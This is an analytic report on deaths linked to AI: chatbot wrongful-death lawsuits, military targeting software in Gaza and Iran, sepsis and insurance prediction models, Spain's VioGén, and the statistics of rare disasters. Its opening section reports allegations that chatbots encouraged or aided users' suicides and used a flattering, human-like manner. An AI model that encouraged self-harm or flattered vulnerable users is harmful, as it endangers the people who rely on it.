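The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. In November 2025 seven sets of plaintiffs asked California's courts to handle eight lawsuits against OpenAI together. Five of the eight are wrongful-death claims, over Adam Raine and four other people aged between 17 and 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Four of the five accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, which is a crime in California, and one of those four also alleges manslaughter. The post's descriptions of the cases come from the plaintiffs' own motion.

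On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and included four later suits, among them the one from Suzanne Adams's estate. OpenAI had supported the request, while the Raines and Adams's estate had opposed it. The *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, as the courts call them, had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The figure comes from a small local outlet, and not all of the suits concern deaths.

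The outcome of the lawsuits depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under product liability law, plaintiffs can win by proving that a defective design caused the harm, without proving that the company was careless. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, while the families point to design decisions such as its human-like manner and flattery. American law also protects online companies from liability for what other people post on their platforms, but it is doubtful that this covers text a company's own software generates.

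Sewell Setzer's case came closest to testing these questions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of it go ahead and said she was "not prepared", at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. According to the family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, she also let claims proceed against Character.AI's two founders and Google, which the plaintiffs accused of helping to launch the company. Lawyers disagree about whether she treated the chatbot as a product. The National Law Review's article says she did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says she left the question open. The court will not resolve this in Setzer's case, because in January 2026 Character.AI and its founders settled with Garcia and with families in other states on undisclosed terms. The settlement does not establish that the chatbot caused a death, since companies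 settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had already sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. Such a claim depends mostly on what the company knew and what it told consumers, so a state might win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

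By early December 2026, none of these cases had produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death. Judges had ruled on whether claims could proceed, and where. By contrast, a jury has held Tesla partly responsible for a death involving its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. A jury in the Raine case would have to decide whether ChatGPT was a cause of one boy's death, which it could do without knowing whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause.

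## Deaths from AI in weapons and military targeting

War may account for most of the deaths to which AI has contributed. This is hard to verify because the military that carries out an air strike holds most of the evidence and rarely has to show it to anyone, whereas families who sue OpenAI can usually show a court the chatbot conversation. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) cites the Gaza health ministry's count of some 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks of the war that began in October 2023, and the Israeli military said it was using AI to select many of its targets. If AI made the difference in 1% of those deaths, that would be 150 people, more than Tuovinen's fatal self-driving accidents and LLMDeathCount's chatbot cases combined.

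### Suggesting a target and attacking one

Targeting software sifts intelligence and suggests people or places to attack, and a human decides whether to act on the suggestion. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to a 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The weapon does this by comparing its surroundings with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user doesn't choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack.

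An autonomous weapon doesn't have to contain AI. A land mine is nearly an example, and so is Israel's Harpy, a flying weapon from the 1980s that can circle for up to nine hours and dives on any air-defence radar it detects. Neither has to infer much. Machine learning lets a weapon look for vehicles and people, which makes different mistakes possible. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst quoted in Rešlová's material, points out that a child in the street won't be carrying a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

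If an autonomous weapon makes that mistake, its software is a but-for cause of the death. Whether targeting software is one depends on what the people involved would have done without its suggestion. The two cases are more alike if those people approve nearly every suggestion within seconds, as some Israeli officers say happened in Gaza.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Much of the argument about military AI in Gaza concerns two Israeli systems that suggest targets. The Gospel suggests buildings and other structures that the army believes militants use, and Lavender suggests people.

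The Israeli military has acknowledged using the Gospel. By mid-December 2023 its forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, and it claimed that the system helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). On November 30, +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call had published an investigation based on interviews with seven anonymous current and former intelligence officials. A former officer described a "mass assassination factory", as Common Dreams' *Israel's AI-Aided Bomb Targeting Creates Massacre 'Factory' in Gaza* reports. The investigation, which Emanzipation (2023) published in German, blamed the software along with the army's wider permission to bomb non-military targets and its looser limits on expected civilian casualties. Because all three changes affected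 the same weeks of bombing, we cannot tell from the death toll how much the software added.

The same two publications described Lavender in April 2024, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. None gave a name. By their account, the army used the system as follows:

1. Staff supplied data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, from which the program learned what characteristics they shared.
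2. The program looked for those characteristics in surveillance data and rated almost everyone in Gaza, a population of 2.3 million, from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant.
3. Officers set a threshold, and anyone rated above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people, most of them suspected junior militants.
4. For each junior suspect, an officer spent about 20 seconds checking that the target was a man, because the two groups have no women in their military wings.
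5. A tracking program called Where's Daddy? sent an alert when the suspect entered his family home, and an officer marked the house for bombing.

Two of the officers said the army had permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied most of this in a reply to the Guardian. The IDF said it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described what the newspaper called a system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts must verify every target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

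The first denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that an Israeli colonel gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. +972 Magazine obtained a recording. The colonel, who headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021, and he insisted that humans make the decisions.

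In the dispute about human checks, however, both sides could be telling the truth, because the IDF mainly describe what their directives require, while the officers describe what they did under pressure to produce more targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published *Gaza* months later.

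### From an error rate to a number of deaths

The best-known figure about Lavender is an error rate of 10 per cent. According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred people on its list by hand and found that it was right about 90 per cent of them. About two weeks into the war, the army then approved its general use. If the whole list was equally reliable, the number of people wrongly marked was

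37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

This is a rough figure. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone could put the true number between about 2,500 and 5,000. The error rate must also have varied, because officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and the list then began to include police officers and civil defence workers. The checkers also had no firm standard, since it was unclear whether someone who helped Hamas without drawing a salary was a member.

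None of these figures is a death count, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and sometimes bombed a house when the suspect was out. The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects stopped after a week or two, about when the army reportedly approved the list. Another said the tracking programs began to include everyone on it only a few weeks later. Their accounts could describe a few hundred strikes or many thousands.

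The error rate also leaves out most of the people at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the army bombed the homes of 1,000 men on the list and that each bomb killed the man and four civilians. Lavender would have misidentified 100 of the men, and those strikes would have killed 500 people who were not militants. The other 900 strikes, on actual militants, would have killed 3,600 civilians. Perfect software would have prevented at most 500 of these 4,100 deaths, because the rest resulted from the decision to bomb family homes.

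Lavender may have mattered more because it made such a long list possible. One officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 18 years at an hour each. +972 Magazine reports that the army first decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, however junior, and turned to automation because it could not research so many people by hand. Without the software, the army might have attacked fewer homes, or it might have accepted weaker evidence or bombed whole districts. The magazine's claim that thousands died "because of the AI program's decisions" depends on what the army would have done without Lavender, which the magazine's sources were in no position to know.

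### Drones in Libya and Ukraine

The best-known case in which an autonomous weapon may have killed someone is from Libya in 2020. Forces of the UN-recognised government were pursuing the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that those troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones or by lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target. It can fly under human control or steer itself by machine vision. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

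Several publications took this to mean that a robot might have hunted people on its own for the first time. The passage doesn't establish this. The panel doesn't say whether ordinary drones or autonomous weapons carried out any particular attack, and a weapon programmed to be able to attack without a connection may not have been used that way. The panel doesn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. It does mention "significant casualties", which The Verge, in an article that Rešlová reproduces, took to mean Haftar's soldiers, but the panel seems to mean the Pantsir air-defence systems that his side was using.

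Kallenborn thought the passage "heavily implies" autonomous use, whereas Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, said that nobody necessarily knew. McDonald added that missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, so it would be hard to attribute any death to one weapon. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied the drone had attacked autonomously, but the company would probably have denied it either way. The case is best left out of a count until someone can name a victim and show how the drone was operating.

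The evidence from Ukraine is better on use, but not on deaths. Ihor Matviyuk's company, Aero Center, builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), he says that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. That figure describes how often the software misses targets, not how often it mistakes a civilian car for a military one, which is more likely to kill someone nobody meant to attack.

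The term "semi-autonomous" covers very different attacks. Often an operator picks out a vehicle on the video feed, and software steers the drone for the last stretch in case jamming cuts the connection. A human has chosen the target, so the software works much like a missile's guidance system. If the drone loses its connection earlier and searches for a target itself, it acts as an autonomous weapon. The wreckage may look the same in both cases. Kallenborn says the Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is operating autonomously or under manual control.

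### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

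The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Military Times reports that Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which helps rank targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

Officials have confirmed that the military used Maven in the campaign. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described its role at a Palantir conference on March 12, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Information about Claude's role comes from press reports, which differ on its scale. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Military Times says the software generated hundreds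 of strike coordinates.

Nobody has officially confirmed that any of this software contributed to the deaths at the school. The original error had nothing to do with AI. The building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but by 2016 a wall separated it from the compound. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site, but in a program that wasn't linked to the main target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record.

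The claim that AI played a role comes from an unpublished Pentagon investigation. Officials familiar with it told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. They said some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

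If Palantir is right about Maven's purpose, the missing warning should not count as a software failure, because Maven was not meant to prevent such mistakes. But Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A recommendation is something the software did, even if it only passed on someone else's mistake.

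Former officials gave a different explanation in March, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the military had built up over decades. If so, the United States might have bombed the school on the first day of any war with Iran, with or without Maven. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. That is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but the military apparently didn't do so here, and the argument doesn't show that the software it did use played no part.

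AI more plausibly contributed by speeding up targeting. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and even an excellent team of analysts would struggle to recheck that many. Officials also blamed cuts to the staff who protect civilians and the government's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. The evidence supports listing the Minab deaths as involving AI, but it does not yet show that the children would have lived if the military had not used AI.

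A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That finding concerns the state's responsibility and would hold whether the school became a target because of Maven, an analyst or an old list.

### Whether commanders or software should answer for the deaths

A commander can be fully responsible for a strike he would never have ordered without the software's suggestion. Defenders of the use of AI often reply that commanders make the decisions, which is a sound answer to the question of whom to punish. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* quotes no evidence that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school, and the admiral in charge of the campaign said humans kept the final authority, but neither point settles what caused the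 deaths.

Critics doubt that the person making the final decision exercises much judgment in practice. One Israeli officer said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from giving a stamp of approval. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, warns that language models can produce false analysis that sounds persuasive, which makes commanders under the pressure of war more likely to accept it. It also cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are old for AI, and they have little bearing on Minab, where the military was wrong about who was inside a building that the software didn't need to recognise.

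The better argument for targeting software is that it could spare civilians. A 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, which Rešlová also reproduces, sets out the view that the software should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, whose standards are not always high. The Israeli officer who said he had "zero added value" similarly said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools for that purpose, according to Lawfare.

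Targeting software can reduce the civilian deaths in each strike and still increase the total. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a week and kills four civilians in each, or 400 in all. It then adopts software that halves the civilian deaths per strike and lets it carry out 400 strikes a week, and it now kills 800 civilians a week. Defenders tend to point to the deaths per strike and critics to the number of strikes. Both can be right, but the weekly toll is the product of the two. The toll over the whole war also depends on whether the additional strikes shorten it, which is much harder to establish.

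### Records that would settle it

For Gaza, investigators would need to know who or what first proposed each target, the target's Lavender rating and the threshold that day, what evidence an officer opened and for how long, and who died. With these records, they could count the strikes on targets that the software first proposed. To estimate how many of those strikes would have happened without it, they could give experienced analysts a random sample of the old cases with the ratings removed, and see how many targets the analysts approved in the time officers had originally. This would be far better evidence than an error rate, although it would not capture the pressure of the first weeks after October 7.

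For drones, a data log like a car's would be enough if it recorded whether the operator was still connected, who or what selected the target, and what the camera showed. Many drones destroy themselves when they attack, so they would have to transmit this information beforehand, or the operator would have to keep a copy of their settings.

The Pentagon may already have the evidence on Minab. Its report could show whether the school was on a target list before Maven processed it, what the software displayed, and whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. In October 2026 officials told reporters that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the November elections. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee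 within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was continuing.

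## Deaths linked to AI in medicine, insurance and public services

Hospitals, insurers and police forces use software to predict which patients will deteriorate, how long someone will need nursing care and which women are in danger from a violent partner. A wrong prediction can contribute to a death without any visible accident. For example, a nurse gets no warning, an insurer stops paying for a bed, or the police check on a woman less often, and the person later dies of an infection, a fall or an assault. These deaths look ordinary because people died in the same ways before the software existed. Unlike a chatbot that gives medical advice, this software leaves no transcript for relatives to find.

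### A missed alarm: Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality.

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-records software, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, who had 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model gave no alert in 1,709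 (67 per cent) of the sepsis cases. It gave alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, but only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the sepsis cases it flagged, only 183 were ones that doctors had not treated promptly.

The model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 63 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model had partly learned to predict what doctors already suspected. A later test supports his explanation, since the model did no better than chance on data from before patients had received any tests or treatment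 (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

Epic replied that hospitals are supposed to tune the model first, and that a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67 per cent of the cases.

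Doctors can recognise sepsis without an alert, so the 1,709 missed cases can't be counted as deaths. The model's failure to give an alert contributes to a death only if staff also overlook the sepsis and earlier treatment would have saved the patient. Even then, the patient is no worse off than in a hospital without the model, unless staff have come to rely on it or have learned to ignore it after many false alarms.

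The 183 useful alerts give a rough idea of what was at stake. Suppose that each could have brought treatment forward by three hours, that 10 per cent of these patients would otherwise have died, and that each hour saved really does cut mortality by about 4 per cent. The number of lives saved would be

183 × 0.10 × 0.12 ≈ 2

over ten months. On the same assumption about mortality, about 255 of the hospital's septic patients would have died in that time, and chance alone would move that number by about 16 either way. Nobody could see two deaths more or fewer in the hospital's own figures.

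In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version ranked a septic patient above a non-septic one 82 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 84 per cent for the old one. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

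The new version also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases began before a blood count was available, and the researchers excluded those cases. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of the remaining cases, the model would have caught only about 42 per cent of all Michigan cases. The study was not designed to measure whether the new version reduces deaths. Epic said that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

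### A refused treatment: UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. An affiliate of UnitedHealth insured him through Medicare Advantage, a private version of the US government's health insurance for older people. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

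UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth makes nH Predict, a program that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) filed by the estates of two patients, Gene B. Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions to override doctors, although it knew that the program had a 90 per cent error rate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* cites a report by the news site STAT that managers had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. UnitedHealth calls the program a guide and told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on the government's criteria and the terms of the plan.

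The 90 per cent figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. By the complaint's estimate, only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 would not be reviewed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all refusals could be much lower than 90 per cent but still far too high.

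A US Senate investigation offers better evidence. It found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to a summary in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). But this finding doesn't separate the effect of nH Predict from the effect of a decision to spend less, which managers could have carried out with a different tool.

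In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict and whether it meant the program to replace doctors' judgment. She did not rule on whether the program decides coverage. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed that September, the company denied almost every allegation except basic facts about the patients.

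In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask permission to sue on behalf of all affected policyholders, and planned for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court may postpone both dates, because in September it told the two sides to propose extensions.

A win for the plaintiffs would establish that the insurer broke its contract, but not that it caused a death. Lokken's case is weak evidence that the refusal killed anyone, because his family paid for the care that the insurer would not cover. McKnight's reports that Tetzloff's family did the same. The patients in most danger are those whose families could not pay and who went home too early. Three more plaintiffs, Carol Clemens, Frank Chester Perry and William Hull, have died since the complaint was amended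 in 2024, and their estates have replaced them as plaintiffs. Several deaths in a few years would be unsurprising among people of this age with serious illnesses and injuries, whatever the insurer had done.

### A low score: Spain's VioGén

When a woman in Spain reports abuse by a partner, police officers ask her a set of questions and enter the answers into VioGén, software the interior ministry introduced in 2007. It rates her risk of further violence from negligible to extreme, and the rating affects how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the rating, but they accept it 95 per cent of the time, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law.

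AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a case where a low risk rating affected a judge's decision. A mother, Itziar P., asked the judge to forbid the father, Ricardo C., from visiting their children. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, he killed their two daughters and himself while the girls were staying with him. The rating was a but-for cause of the girls' deaths if the judge would have granted the request after a higher rating, but nobody can be sure of that because the judge also had other reasons for refusing.

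The New York Times reports in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) that current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. One was Lobna Hemid, whose husband murdered her after she was rated at low risk. A review of 98 killings found that 55 of the victims had been rated at negligible or low risk, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 747*.

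More than half of the 98 victims had these low ratings, but so did 83 per cent of the 92,000 women with active cases. If the ratings had no predictive value, about 81 of the victims would have had low ones. The figures imply that a woman with a medium or higher rating was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower one. The comparison is rough, because the killings took place between 2010 and 2022 and the caseload is from 2024. It may also understate how well the ratings predict risk, because police protection probably prevented some killings of women with higher ratings.

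VioGén distinguishes between women in more and less danger, but a low or medium rating does not guarantee safety. About 14 per cent of women rated low reported further harm. In early 2025 a woman known as Lina died three weeks after the police had rated her risk as medium. NDTV's *Police Algorithm Said Woman Faces 'Medium' Risk, She Was Killed Weeks Later* (2025) reports that officers arrested her former partner.

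VioGén should be compared with what police officers would decide without it, but there is little independent evidence on that. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) reports that published studies of VioGén are fairly positive, but that critics object that the researchers work on the tool with the government. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that in 2018 the ministry did not take up an offer of a free, confidential audit from Eticas, a firm that examines algorithms. The government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025.

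VioGén is a borderline case of AI. It scores answers to a fixed questionnaire, using weights its developers chose by applying conventional statistics to past cases. The first version of Epic's model also used fixed weights from a statistical regression. Both systems estimate a person's risk from patterns in earlier cases, which the Boeing software did not do. A count that includes one should therefore include the other, and both qualify as AI under a definition that requires only inference from inputs.

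### What reports about medical devices show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. A Reuters investigation published in February 2026 found at least 1,401 such reports about devices with AI, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software or algorithms, according to a summary in Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

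The main example was TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In its first three years or so on the market, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least 10 patients were reportedly injured, as Aaj News relays in *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026). Two patients who had strokes are suing, and one argues that the device was safer before the change. TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection", according to Gizmodo's *The Last Person You Want Handling Your Surgery Is a Hallucinating Robot*.

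The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the AI injured anyone. Surgeons may have used TruDi in many more operations after 2021, and the reports don't give the number of operations. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* notes that FDA reports may be incomplete and are not meant to determine causes.

A count of such reports can be misleading. KFF Health News found more than 4,500 reports in which the HeartMate 3, a heart pump without AI, may have caused or contributed to a patient's death. Doctors implant it in people with severe heart failure, many of whom would have died sooner without it.

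These records are also likely to miss deaths that Epic's model or nH Predict might cause. A surgeon notices when an instrument goes into the wrong place, but when Epic's model fails to raise an alert, a nurse has nothing to report. Deaths linked to nH Predict are likely to be missed because an insurer's forecast isn't a medical device.

### Evidence that medical AI saves lives

Other sepsis software has had better results than Epic's. A 2022 study in *Nature Medicine* followed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, as it monitored about 590,000 patients in five hospitals. The researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative difference of nearly a fifth, when a clinician confirmed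 the alert within three hours than when nobody did. One of the researchers had founded a company that sells the system.

The study was not randomised, and all the patients in the comparison had triggered an alert. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards, where patients do better anyway. The study is therefore stronger evidence for responding quickly than for the software. A 2024 study of another system, COMPOSER, comes closer to measuring the software's effect, because it compared deaths before and after two emergency departments in San Diego adopted the system. Mortality among 6,217 patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, although other changes could explain part of the fall.

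The study with the strongest design is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, in which researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. For half the women, two radiologists read every scan, which is the usual practice. For the other half, software first scored each scan for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. Radiologists found 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it. Using the software reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same.

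Some cancers would never have made the woman ill, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. The researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often dangerous ones that a scan missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the software caused many more cancers to be missed. The trial did not show whether the software reduces deaths, which would take many more years of follow-up.

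### What hospitals and insurers would have to publish

Because these deaths look like ordinary ones, only a comparison between populations can reveal most of them. The best comparison would be a trial in which randomly chosen hospitals switch on a sepsis model several months before the others. If 10 per cent of patients with sepsis die, the trial would need about 16,000 patients in each group to detect a fall to 9 per cent or a rise to 11 per cent, by the rule of thumb used for a chatbot trial. It would need somewhat more if whole hospitals are assigned together. The four health systems in the 2026 study had only 7,401 cases in total, but 731 hospitals were using Epic's new version, so a large trial would be feasible.

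Existing records could also provide good evidence. Patients who score just below an alert threshold are almost as ill as those just above it, but only the second group triggers an alert. If mortality is abruptly lower just above the threshold, the alerts are probably saving lives. Researchers could make the same comparison between women who score just below and just above the threshold for VioGén's medium level, provided the police treat the two groups differently.

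For comparisons like these, each organisation would have to publish different figures, or give them to independent researchers:

- A hospital would need to provide every score, the alert threshold, the software version, the time of treatment, and whether the patient was alive 30 days later. It should include the patients who never triggered an alert.
- An insurer would need to provide the predicted length of care, the length the doctor requested and the length it paid for. It should add any appeals, returns to hospital and deaths in the following months, including those of patients who did not appeal.

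With the insurer's figures, researchers could compare similar patients from before and after the company adopted the software. They could also compare the company's patients with similar patients of insurers that never adopted it. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth may not produce all of these figures, because the court has excused the company from handing over the data nH Predict is based on.

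## What few deaths can show about rare disasters

No AI accident or attack has killed millions of people, and those who argue for calm cite this as evidence that none will. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the record is, how much disasters vary in size, and whether small disasters have the same causes as large ones.

### Which risks four quiet years rule out

Suppose a surgeon has performed 300 operations of one kind without losing a patient. If each operation carried a 1 per cent risk of death, the chance of such a record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Statisticians conventionally treat a result that unlikely as more than luck, so the record rules out risks above 1 per cent. The risk could be much lower, but the record can hardly distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million.

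The general version is called the rule of three. After n independent trials without an event, the highest risk per trial that is still plausible is about 3/n. It comes from solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

for the risk p. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no more dangerous than American drivers were in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, which would be too few to show this even if no one had died.

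Safety is also easiest to show when the record is perfect. If self-driving cars sometimes kill people, but 20 per cent less often than human drivers do, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of showing the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 500 years to cover that distance. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, a perfect record over 3.9 million miles would be enough.

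For a catastrophe, the natural trial is a year. About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The shortcut 3/n is too crude for so few trials, but the full equation gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only yearly risks above about 53 per cent, and hardly anyone believes the risk is that high. A yearly risk of 10 per cent would make a catastrophe more likely than not within seven years, yet there would still be a 66 per cent chance of none in the first four. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 per cent would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

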